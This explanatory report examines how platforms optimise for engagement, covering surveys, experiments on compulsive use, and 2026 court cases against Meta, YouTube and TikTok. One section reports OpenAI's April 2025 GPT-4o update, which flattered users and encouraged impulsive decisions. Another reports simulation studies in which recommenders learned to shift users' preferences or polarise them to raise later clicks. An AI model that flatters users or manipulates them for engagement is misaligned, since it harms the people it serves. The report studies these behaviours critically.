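### Satisfaction surveys and other signals

When YouTube moved to watch time, Goodrow treated longer viewing as happier viewing "by definition". The company could test this with surveys, which ask a sample of viewers what they thought of a particular video. One 2018 version offered five answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". The choices lean towards praise because people seldom pick anything below four on an ordinary five-point scale.

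Most viewers never answer a survey about any given video, so YouTube uses the answers it gets to train a model that predicts how everyone else would have answered. Its ranking software combines these predictions with predictions of clicks and viewing time. A video that people watch to the end but rate poorly can therefore rank below one they rate highly.

The predictions can be quite weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predicted and actual survey answers was about 0.2, which means the model accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. This may be enough to improve a feed on average over billions of choices, but not to tell which viewers are unhappy.

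A rating of one video also doesn't measure how someone feels about a whole evening of watching. Someone can enjoy each of thirty short videos and still wish they had stopped after five. YouTube has also asked about whole visits, but a 2023 question about problems on its home page listed spoilers, clickbait, too many celebrities and too few new topics. Users who had spent longer than they intended could report that only under "other problem".

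Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, universities and a research institute. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement strongly increases retention, and that adding other signals can increase it further. Participants generally believed that many measures of quality have this effect, and the long tests at Facebook and YouTube support that belief. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. Several reported that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, though other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this point, so the case for surveys rests largely on companies' unpublished experience.

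Sometimes a better signal does reduce visits. Narayanan describes how Facebook trained a model in early 2021 on users' judgments of whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The first successful version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker one. As with the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric, the company adopted the new signal only as far as it could without reducing use too much.

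Retention is a better target than minutes if people who regret their time on an app eventually leave. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform", but it also counts people who have tried for months to stop opening an app and still open it every morning. A company that replaced minutes with retention could stop rewarding some kinds of compulsive use while still rewarding this kind.

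### Approval as a target

Asking people for their approval can also go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, completing the release on 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been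 keeping flattery in check. Users had approved of individual answers but could not judge how months of such answers would affect them. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

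## How much engagement is compulsive: models and experiments, 2019 to 2026

Watch time, return visits and thumbs-up ratings don't show whether a person was trying to stop. To study this, some researchers have built models of people who consume more than they want to, while others have made stopping easier in experiments and measured how much usage fell.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as enjoyment will refill the bowl, although the guest may hope someone takes it away. Like the host, the platform in their model aims to make people happy, without regard for advertising revenue, but can see only how much they consume.

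In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item the user has just seen appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

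Three numbers describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested. The model compares this with W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the content's "span", the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is its "moreishness", the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go on to the next.

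A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1 / (1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self is no longer interested, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, and these chances sum to an average of p / (1 − p) extra items. The user loses W on each, because they give up something else and get nothing in return.

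expected items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective self keeps the user away and the platform gets no engagement at all.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The user then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform now makes its content more moreish without changing anything else:

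| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every change except the last lengthens sessions, so a platform that judged the changes by session length would keep launching them. At 0.85, a visit would bring nearly six unwanted items and leave the user worse off than staying away, so the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

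The platform could also have reached the same average session length, 15 items, by making the content interesting for longer. If it had left p at zero and raised q to about 0.933, the user would have wanted all 15 items and gained 7.5.

The equations also imply a limit on how much compulsive use people will tolerate. Users keep coming back as long as they lose less from the unwanted items than they gain from the wanted ones, so the unwanted share of a session can rise to (v − W) / v. That share is a third in this example and would be two-thirds if v were 3. Because people tolerate more compulsive use of products they value highly, retention is a weak safeguard for those products.

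Moreishness can be good for users, since the posts that hook people may also be the better ones. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, the user's net benefit peaks at about 9.7, when p is 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. Engagement peaks at about 24 items, when p is 0.93 and the net benefit has fallen back to zero. A platform that kept increasing engagement would help its users at first and then harm them, and it couldn't detect the change from session lengths until people left.

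Engagement and benefit can also diverge when content takes longer to satisfy people but gives them less per item, such as a series of instructional videos where one short one would do. Cristos Goodrow, who gave feedback on the paper, posed much the same choice in his bow-tie example at YouTube. But maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if hardly any of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

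Two practical tests follow from the model. A reminder to take a break gives the reflective self a chance to decide whether to continue, and autoplay makes such chances rarer. If many people leave when the reminder appears, the content was probably moreish. A platform could also check whether longer sessions coincide with fewer people choosing to visit.

The model assumes that users can estimate what a visit will be worth, that their tastes never change, and that the mix of content stays the same throughout a session. It also assumes that the reflective self is right, though someone who planned an early night and stayed up for a wonderful film might disagree. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) drops the strict division between selves and has people weigh an item's "enrichment" against its "temptation" each time they choose. Neither model measures how compulsive the use of any real platform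 is, which would require data.

### Bad recommendations without compulsion

Maximising engagement can serve users badly even when they have perfect self-control. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows each user two items at a time. Popular items are moderately good for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and have negative value for the rest. If one user in a hundred loves them, for example, they are worth 99 to that person and −1 to everyone else, before some random variation. Users always choose what is best for them, whether that is one of the items or doing something else.

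The platform counts a choice worth 99 to the user the same as a choice worth 1. If fans of the niche are rare enough, it maximises engagement by always showing everyone popular items, so it never finds out who the fans are. An alternative policy starts by showing one item of each kind and stops showing niche items if the user's choices suggest they aren't a fan. For a platform that values each period 1% less than the one before, the alternative reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53.4%. For one that values only the current period, it reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. These percentages depend on how much the model's rare fans value niche items, so they don't estimate what a real platform is losing.

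*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) also models the people who make the content. Creators can put effort into quality or into tricks such as misleading headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users dislike tricks and won't consume content that leaves them worse off than doing something else, so creators who use more tricks must also provide more quality. If tricks start to take more effort, creators use fewer of them and need less quality to compensate, so the average quality of what people consume can fall.

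In the model, ranking by engagement can also leave users worse off than random recommendations would, and can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. These results hold only under particular conditions, and a real platform cannot observe quality directly. Still, both models give reason not to treat every failure of engagement ranking as evidence of compulsion, because people may get poor recommendations and still be able to stop whenever they like.

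### Paying people to use their phones less

The best-known estimate of compulsive use comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In 2020 the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists then tested two treatments, assigning each at random.

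The first treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that social media use is partly a habit, since using it less for a while made people want it less afterwards.

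The second treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. Once they reached a limit, the phone blocked the app, and most participants could not immediately override the block. Limits were optional, but 78% of participants set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use in the group offered limits fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they could stop using the apps whenever they wanted.

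The economists' main estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits reduced use by only 22 minutes, so more than half of the estimate comes from a model. In the model, poor self-control makes people use the apps more today, which strengthens the habit and increases their use tomorrow. Removing the self-control problem would therefore reduce use by more in the long run than it did in 12 weeks. The size of this additional effect depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to them. The economists also assume that the limits removed self-control problems completely, which probably makes the estimate too low.

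About 16% is therefore the more directly observed figure, and 31% is a reasonable estimate of the long-run effect. Both include web browsing, so neither figure is for social media alone. The economists also guided participants in setting limits to match their ideal use, and expect that simply offering the limits would have had a smaller effect.

People varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief published in June 2026 by the same economists, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The participants were not representative of American adults, and weighting the results to match the national population increased the estimate. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before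 short videos had spread to most platforms.

People can use a product more than they want to and still be better off with it. The brief puts the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the value people get from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Paying people to cut back improved their concentration but had no statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

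The experiment changed the total time people spent, so it can't show how much of the 31% comes from infinite scroll, autoplay or ranking. The minutes a particular feature adds could also be much more or much less compulsive than the average minute. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time.

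### Switching off autoplay

A University of Chicago experiment comes close to this test. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 regular Netflix viewers in the United States in the summer of 2023. Half turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, and the other half left it on. A browser extension checked their settings, and participants gave the researchers viewing records that Netflix had supplied on request.

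Without autoplay, people watched 21 minutes a day less than they otherwise would have, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, so the 21 minutes is the difference between a large rise and a smaller one. It is about two-fifths of the 50 minutes a day that participants had normally watched, which seems like a lot for one setting, and with only 38 people in each group, chance may have inflated it. The result for sessions is clearer, because their length stayed about the same in the control group and fell in the group without autoplay.

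Some of the lost minutes may have had no viewer. Several participants said they fell asleep to Netflix or had it on in the background, and the records don't show whether anyone was watching. Those minutes would count as engagement without being either compulsive or enjoyable.

After the experiment, about half of the people who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, a third planned to leave it off, and 13% were undecided. One person who wanted it back didn't want to get out of bed to find the remote. Another participant said that pressing a button for each episode had made them notice how many they were watching. Going by these choices, autoplay is a convenience for about half of viewers, and perhaps a third are better off without it. Participants chose without knowing how much the setting had affected their viewing, and before the study 95% of them had felt in control of their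 time on Netflix.

### Replacing infinite scroll

The evidence on infinite scroll is thinner. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested four versions of TikTok's website with 20 people aged 21 to 28, who browsed their own feeds in a laboratory. Each person tried all four, in varying order. One was the normal feed, one stopped after a set number of videos until the user chose to load more, one required a tap to play each video, and one combined these two changes.

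Participants rated how much control they felt they had. The average was 4.56 for the normal feed and 4.75 for a feed that occasionally paused at a "load more" button, a difference small enough to be chance. The average rose to 5.25 when participants had to tap to play each video. This suggests that autoplay affects people's sense of control on TikTok more than infinite scroll does, but the difference may reflect the number of interruptions, because tapping to play interrupts people at every video.

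The participants generally preferred the "load more" version. One said they opened TikTok to be "carried along" and would find it frustrating to start each video, but that an occasional pause made them slightly more aware of the time. People overestimated how long they had used the normal feed by about four and a half minutes on average. That doesn't fit the common idea that infinite scroll makes people lose track of time, although infinite scroll might still make it harder to stop.

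The experiment couldn't test whether it did, because the researchers ended each session themselves after 4 to 12 minutes. A better test would randomly assign thousands of people to a feed with occasional stopping points for several months, measure how much less they used it, and then let them choose which version to keep. Platforms could run this test easily, but outside researchers would find it much harder, particularly on phones, where they can't readily modify an app.

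### Ranked feeds and what people say they want

People spent less time on chronological feeds in Facebook's tests, but that doesn't show whether they missed the ranked ones. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people directly. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

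Users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. Extra time with so little extra approval would be expected if the ranking partly exploited impulse, but it doesn't prove that. The ranking might help people find a few tweets they love, which an average over ten tweets would mostly hide. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and rating 20 tweets in a survey is quite different from scrolling.

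Ranking by what people said they wanted also had a drawback, because considered preferences can be one-sided without being compulsive. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets this way, the selection became less angry and partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a longer trial on X (formerly Twitter), in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement, but moving others in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. This may be partly because the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, mainly those of conservative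 activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was gone. If so, an experiment that turns off a ranking for a few weeks can understate the ranking's effect, because users still follow the accounts it led them to.

### Why survey estimates differ

Survey estimates of problematic use range from about 2% of users to more than 40%. Much of the variation comes from differences in how severe a problem must be before researchers count it.

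Cheng, Burke and Davis, who worked at Facebook, surveyed 20,000 of its American users for *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019). They estimated that at most 3.1% of American users reported both a lack of control over their use and a serious negative effect on their sleep, relationships, or work or school performance.

The same study combined the survey with Facebook's records of people's activity. Those with problematic use spent more time on the site, especially at night, but a smaller share of it on News Feed and a larger share looking at profiles. They also messaged friends more and were more likely to be going through something like a breakup. This suggests that compulsive use isn't entirely due to feeds. Checking an ex-partner's profile late at night can be compulsive, and Facebook had profiles before it had a feed. People with problematic use also rated Facebook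 as more valuable to them, which fits the model's implication that people tolerate more unwanted use of products they value.

In November 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported a much higher figure from leaked Facebook research. About one user in eight said that compulsive use harmed their sleep, work, parenting or relationships, which would be roughly 360 million people worldwide. The figure was around 10% in the United States and 25% in India and the Philippines. Differences between countries explain part of the gap with the published study's 3.1%, but the American figures still differ by a factor of three, most likely because the published study set a stricter threshold. A company also has some reason to prefer a strict definition when it publishes and a broad one when looking for problems to fix.

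Allcott and colleagues found that 41% of their participants often or always had at least one experience associated with more severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. Requiring only one symptom sets a very low threshold, and the questions were about phones in general. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Anderson and Wood instead counted Instagram users who had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. Only 2% of a sample of 380 met that threshold, although 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted.

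Anderson and Wood conclude that people overestimate their addiction, which is correct if "addicted" means having a set of clinical symptoms. But many people who call themselves addicted to Instagram probably mean only that they use it more than they would like, and 18% is a plausible figure for that.

These percentages are shares of people, so they cannot be compared directly with the 31% from the payment experiment, which is a share of minutes. Suppose ten people each use an app for 100 minutes a day and would each prefer 70. Then 30% of the minutes are unwanted, though perhaps none of the ten has a serious problem. The unwanted share would also be 30% if nine of them were content with their 100 minutes and the tenth, who was in serious trouble, used the app for 400 minutes but wanted to use it for 10.

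### Whether to call it addiction

Allcott and colleagues use an economic definition of addiction, which combines habit formation, in which use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, with self-control problems, in which people consume more than they would have chosen in advance. The definition doesn't require an illness, and they apply it to cigarettes too. Their experiment found both elements. Addiction doesn't require a drug either. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization listed gaming disorder as a medical condition in 2018.

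The DSM-5, however, does not list social media addiction as a disorder, and researchers still disagree about how to define it. Facebook's own researchers, according to the Journal, didn't regard the problems they had found as clinical addiction. Anderson and Wood argue that most frequent use is better described as habit. Someone who automatically opens Instagram whenever they wait for a bus has a strong habit but may feel no craving and suffer no harm. In a second study, with 824 people, Anderson and Wood found that prompting users to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it and blame themselves more. If the word makes it harder for people to change their behaviour, that is a reason to use it sparingly, though it doesn't show the word is inaccurate.

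The payment experiment also gives the sceptics some support. Six weeks after the payments ended, people were using the apps only 8% less than the control group, so the habit was real but modest. During the experiment, they cut back by nearly an hour a day without becoming noticeably happier or less anxious, which would be surprising if the typical user had a disorder that involves continuing despite harmful consequences. But a minority may have benefited a great deal without moving the average much, and three weeks may be too short for benefits to appear.

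Much of the dispute arises because economists are estimating how much use people would rather avoid, while clinicians want to know how many people are ill. A third of use could be unwanted in the economists' sense even if only a few per cent of users had anything like a clinical addiction. "Addiction" is therefore defensible as an economic term but misleading about the typical user. Kleinberg and colleagues chose "moreishness" partly for this reason, since their model has unwanted use without the lasting changes that formal models of addiction include.

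### Whether software could learn to make people more compulsive

A recommender system that ranks by predicted watch time can exploit compulsive habits without creating any. To make people more compulsive other than by accident, it would have to choose items for their effect on what people do later.

Nothing would lead a system that ranks items by their immediate results to do this. Suppose video A would keep a viewer watching for 10 minutes today and not change their later viewing, while video B would keep them watching for only 8 minutes today but add a minute on each of the next five days. Ranking by today's minutes puts A first. A system trained by reinforcement learning adjusts its choices to increase a total reward over time, so if that total covered all six days, it would learn to prefer B, by 13 minutes to 10. It could learn this without any concept of habit. The total would be the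 same whether B had given the viewer a lasting interest in chess or made it harder for them to put down their phone.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a system trained only on immediate results can come to pursue longer-term ones by accident. They trained several simulated recommenders in parallel to predict users' next clicks, and added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Each recommender kept the same simulated users throughout, so one that happened to make its users easier to predict would do better in later comparisons, and the outer loop would copy it. Moving the recommenders between groups of users reduced the effect, because a recommender no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

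A/B tests can work like this outer loop. If people stay in the same group for months, as they did in Facebook's notification test, and a model strengthens their habits, the extra use counts in its favor.

Two other teams studied systems designed to plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement changed the tastes of simulated users more than those trained for immediate engagement did. They could reduce this effect by penalising changes beyond those that would have happened without the system's influence. Evans and Kasirzadeh, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), simulated readers of political news. Their system learned to show polarising posts early because polarised readers clicked more later.

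All three results come from simulations in which the researchers decided how recommendations would change users. They show that a learning system can find and exploit such an effect if it exists, but not that real people change in the same way or as easily. The simulated changes were in interests and political views, not in compulsive use itself.

There is some evidence that real people change in ways a system could exploit. In the payment experiment, using the apps less for three weeks reduced later use, which suggests that getting people to use them more would increase it. On X, the ranked feed changed which accounts people followed, and those changes lasted. Google researchers reported in 2019 that YouTube was running a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards added up over several hours. Rewards over that period might teach a system to prolong an evening's viewing,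 but they don't directly reward it for creating habits that take months to form.

No study has demonstrated that a deployed system has learned to make its users more compulsive. A platform could test for this by giving one group a short-horizon recommender and another a long-horizon one for several months, then moving everyone to the same feed. If the long-horizon group then found it harder than the other group to keep to time limits they had set themselves, the recommender would have changed the users as well as their recommendations.

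## What courts and regulators found about purpose, 2021 to 2026

Platforms could run most of the missing experiments themselves, and they have run many tests they never published. Lawsuits have made some of those tests public. In November 2021, after The Wall Street Journal reported on Frances Haugen's leaked documents, a bipartisan group of American state attorneys general began investigating Instagram. Dozens of states sued its owner, Meta, in October 2023, and families and school districts have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat.

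Lawyers suing the companies picked most of the passages that have become public. A damaging sentence may come from a junior employee or from a proposal that nobody adopted, so it matters who wrote it and what the company did next.

### Goals for time spent

At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer showed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he set goals of raising time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg answered that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

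The lawyer also presented a 2022 document with milestones for Instagram, including a rise in average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg said these were not goals but a rough check for senior management. Teams may still treat a forecast of 46 minutes as a target if managers question a result of 43. Nothing public shows how Meta responded when Instagram fell short of a milestone.

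These documents establish that executives wanted people to spend more time on the apps, but not that executives wanted people to stay longer than they wished to. A company that just made better videos could have had the same milestones.

### Knowledge of compulsive use

The evidence about what Meta knew is stronger. According to a plaintiffs' brief in federal court, described by Time in November 2025, the survey behind Facebook's 3.1% estimate of problematic use put another 55% of users in a milder category. Meta left that figure out of the published study, so readers saw only the severe cases. A category that broad probably includes many people who simply regretted a wasted evening, but Meta still had evidence that milder problems were common.

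The same brief quotes an Instagram researcher who wrote to colleagues that Instagram was a drug and that "We're basically pushers." Meta said the plaintiffs were relying on cherry-picked quotations. That objection is fair for this quotation, which reads like dark humour and doesn't show what any manager decided.

TikTok's own research linked compulsive use to anxiety and to poorer memory and empathy, and found that it interfered with sleep, work and school. NPR reported this in October 2024 from a Kentucky lawsuit whose blacked-out passages reporters could still read. The research shows that the company was studying what it called compulsive use, but the findings are correlations and don't show that TikTok caused the problems.

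At Tennessee's trial against Meta in the summer of 2026, a Meta safety executive told jurors that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram, but believed the evidence so far showed only "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. But Facebook's own definition of problematic use already included a lack of control. The distinction between addiction and problematic use matters more to a clinician than to the question of whether Meta knew that some people were using its products against their own wishes.

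### Remedies that companies tested

TikTok's reminder for teenagers who reach 60 minutes a day is the best-documented remedy. In the tests described in the Kentucky complaint, average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok released the tool as tested. One of the company's measures of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok replied that the complaint used misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context.

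More context probably wouldn't change the meaning of the project manager's sentence, though others at the company may have disagreed with it. A team that wanted to help teenagers stop would have regarded a fall of 90 seconds as a failure and tried something stronger. But TikTok kept the remedy, which hardly worked, and the public evidence doesn't include a more effective version that it turned down. The test therefore doesn't show the company rejecting a remedy because engagement fell.

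From 2019, Meta's Project Daisy tested hiding the number of likes on Instagram posts. According to the plaintiffs' brief, users in the tests became less likely to feel worse about themselves. Meta then decided against hiding likes for everyone, and the brief quotes an internal judgement that the change was "pretty negative to FB metrics". In 2021 Meta made hiding likes optional instead, saying that some people preferred to see the counts.

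Both reasons could be true, and Meta may have weighed them together. Daisy was mainly meant to reduce unflattering comparisons with other people, so it is a poor test of compulsive use. The plaintiffs have found good evidence that Meta weighed a benefit to users against its metrics, but they have not yet found a clear example in which that benefit was being able to stop using its apps.

That August, Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who also testified in Tennessee, told a federal jury in Oakland that Meta had focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even when this harmed them. He explained that Meta earns nothing from people who stop using its products (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). He also testified that some safety features were "designed to fail", objecting to protections that users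 had to switch on themselves. His time at the company makes him a useful witness to its priorities, but "designed to fail" is a claim about other people's intentions. A tool could also be ineffective because nobody rewarded the team for making it work.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of the private lawsuits to reach a jury was brought by a woman known in court as K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the trial. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the products had hooked her as a child and worsened her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the remaining defendants.

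On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had each been negligent in designing or operating its platform, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It also found that each had failed to warn users adequately of a danger that it knew about or should have known about. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%.

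The jurors then added $3 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to $6 million. California allows such damages only when a defendant has acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can mean either intending to injure someone or despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The jury could therefore punish the companies for carrying on despite a known danger, without concluding that anyone wanted K.G.M. to be unable to stop.

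Meta argued that no single app could explain a teenager's mental health and pointed to the plaintiff's difficult home life. Google said the case rested on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it described as a streaming platform, not a social media site. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July. The verdict applies to one person's injuries, so it doesn't establish how often the products harm other users. Lawyers on both sides still treated it as a guide to what thousands of similar claims might be worth.

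### The New Mexico verdict

A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. New Mexico had sued under a consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, and accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Much of the evidence concerned adults who used Facebook and Instagram to find and exploit children.

The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices, which under the Act means taking grossly unfair advantage of people's lack of knowledge, experience or capacity. It then counted the violations. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each, so the $375 million total implies at least 75,000 violations.

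Compulsive use was part of this case, and Aza Raskin testified, but the jury didn't have to decide whether infinite scroll or any other feature caused compulsive use. A company could lose such a case over a good product if it lied about the risks, so the larger award is weaker evidence about the design of feeds than the $6 million one.

### Sessions and minutes

Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist said at Tennessee's trial that the company aims to increase the number of sessions by teenagers, not the time they spend in the app. He conceded that time had been rising too.

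A session is one visit to the app, and the two measures are closely related:

minutes per day = sessions per day × average minutes per session

Suppose a teenager opens Instagram 12 times a day for six minutes each time, for a total of 72 minutes. If new notifications raise the number of visits to 15 and their length stays the same, the total rises to 90 minutes. A team could get this result without setting a goal for time spent. The total would stay at 72 minutes only if visits shortened to 4.8 minutes each.

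The data scientist's distinction is therefore meaningful, but it helps Meta less than it might seem to. A sessions goal gives teams less reason to favour features that only lengthen visits, as infinite scroll can, but more reason to favour notifications and anything else that brings people back, whether or not they wanted to come.

If, as he testified, Meta replaced goals for minutes of use with goals for number of sessions, the 2014 and 2015 emails are poor evidence of what Instagram's teams were told to increase in 2026. But executives knew that time spent was increasing, so they at least foresaw the increase.

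Tennessee joined the national settlement that Meta and the states announced on 26 August. The settlement covered the joining states' own cases as well as the federal one.

### The states' settlement with Meta

The federal trial in Oakland had begun on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting their claims first. The states accused Meta of designing features that addicted children, deceiving the public about the harm, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started testifying the evening before the settlement, and Zuckerberg had not yet testified.

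Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the agreement, but New Mexico did not. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) puts the payment between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree to similar terms. Meta will pay over ten years. Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $550 million a day, so even the maximum is roughly three days' revenue a year.

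The announcements said the deal needed court approval, which it got the same day. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers about the details before approving it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the jury reached no verdict on the states' claims.

A settlement with Meta will by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and only a parent can lift the limit. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a block on use from midnight to 6am and a ban on notifications overnight and during the school day. Instagram and Facebook must hide like counts from teenagers, which Meta had decided against doing after Project Daisy, and offer them a feed that isn't personalised. An independent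 auditor will check that Meta complies.

Techopedia's *Meta’s $17 Billion Child Safety Settlement Puts a Meter on the Machine*, which quotes the agreement, reports a limit of 60 minutes on each app within the two-hour total. It also says that messaging and long videos fall under separate rules. Pauses will interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes of total use for the day.

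Infinite scroll and autoplay both remain under the agreement. It makes limits on autoplay an "Optional Protective Setting", so videos will still start by themselves unless someone changes the setting. The personalised feed also remains, and teenagers will have to choose the alternative. James Rubinowitz, a litigator, complained to Techopedia that the states "took the check instead" after going to trial to demand the removal of these features.

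He has a point about the features, but the time limit may do more than he acknowledges. Once a teenager reaches two hours, no change to the feed can add more time that day, so Meta will gain less from features that lengthen use among its heaviest teenage users, who are also the most likely to be using it compulsively. The limits change very little for a teenager who spends 50 minutes a day on Instagram and wishes it were 20.

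The pauses also affect long sessions more than short, frequent ones. A teenager who opens the apps 24 times a day for five minutes each time will reach the two-hour limit without triggering the 15-minute pause. If Instagram's goal is more sessions, this is the kind of use it wants to increase.

Much of the rest depends on Meta's competitors. If they accept comparable terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the nighttime block will run from 10pm to 7am. Ortutay and Chan report that, according to Meta, about $5.3 billion of the states' money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying as much as Meta. (Meta's figure is based on a larger total of $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate award for Texas.) Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, argued that the limits would work only if other companies adopted them, because teenagers move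 easily between apps.

This is convenient for Meta, which would prefer its rivals to have the same restrictions. But a company that makes its product easier to leave may well lose users to one that doesn't, and an industry-wide agreement would remove that disadvantage.

### The European Commission's findings

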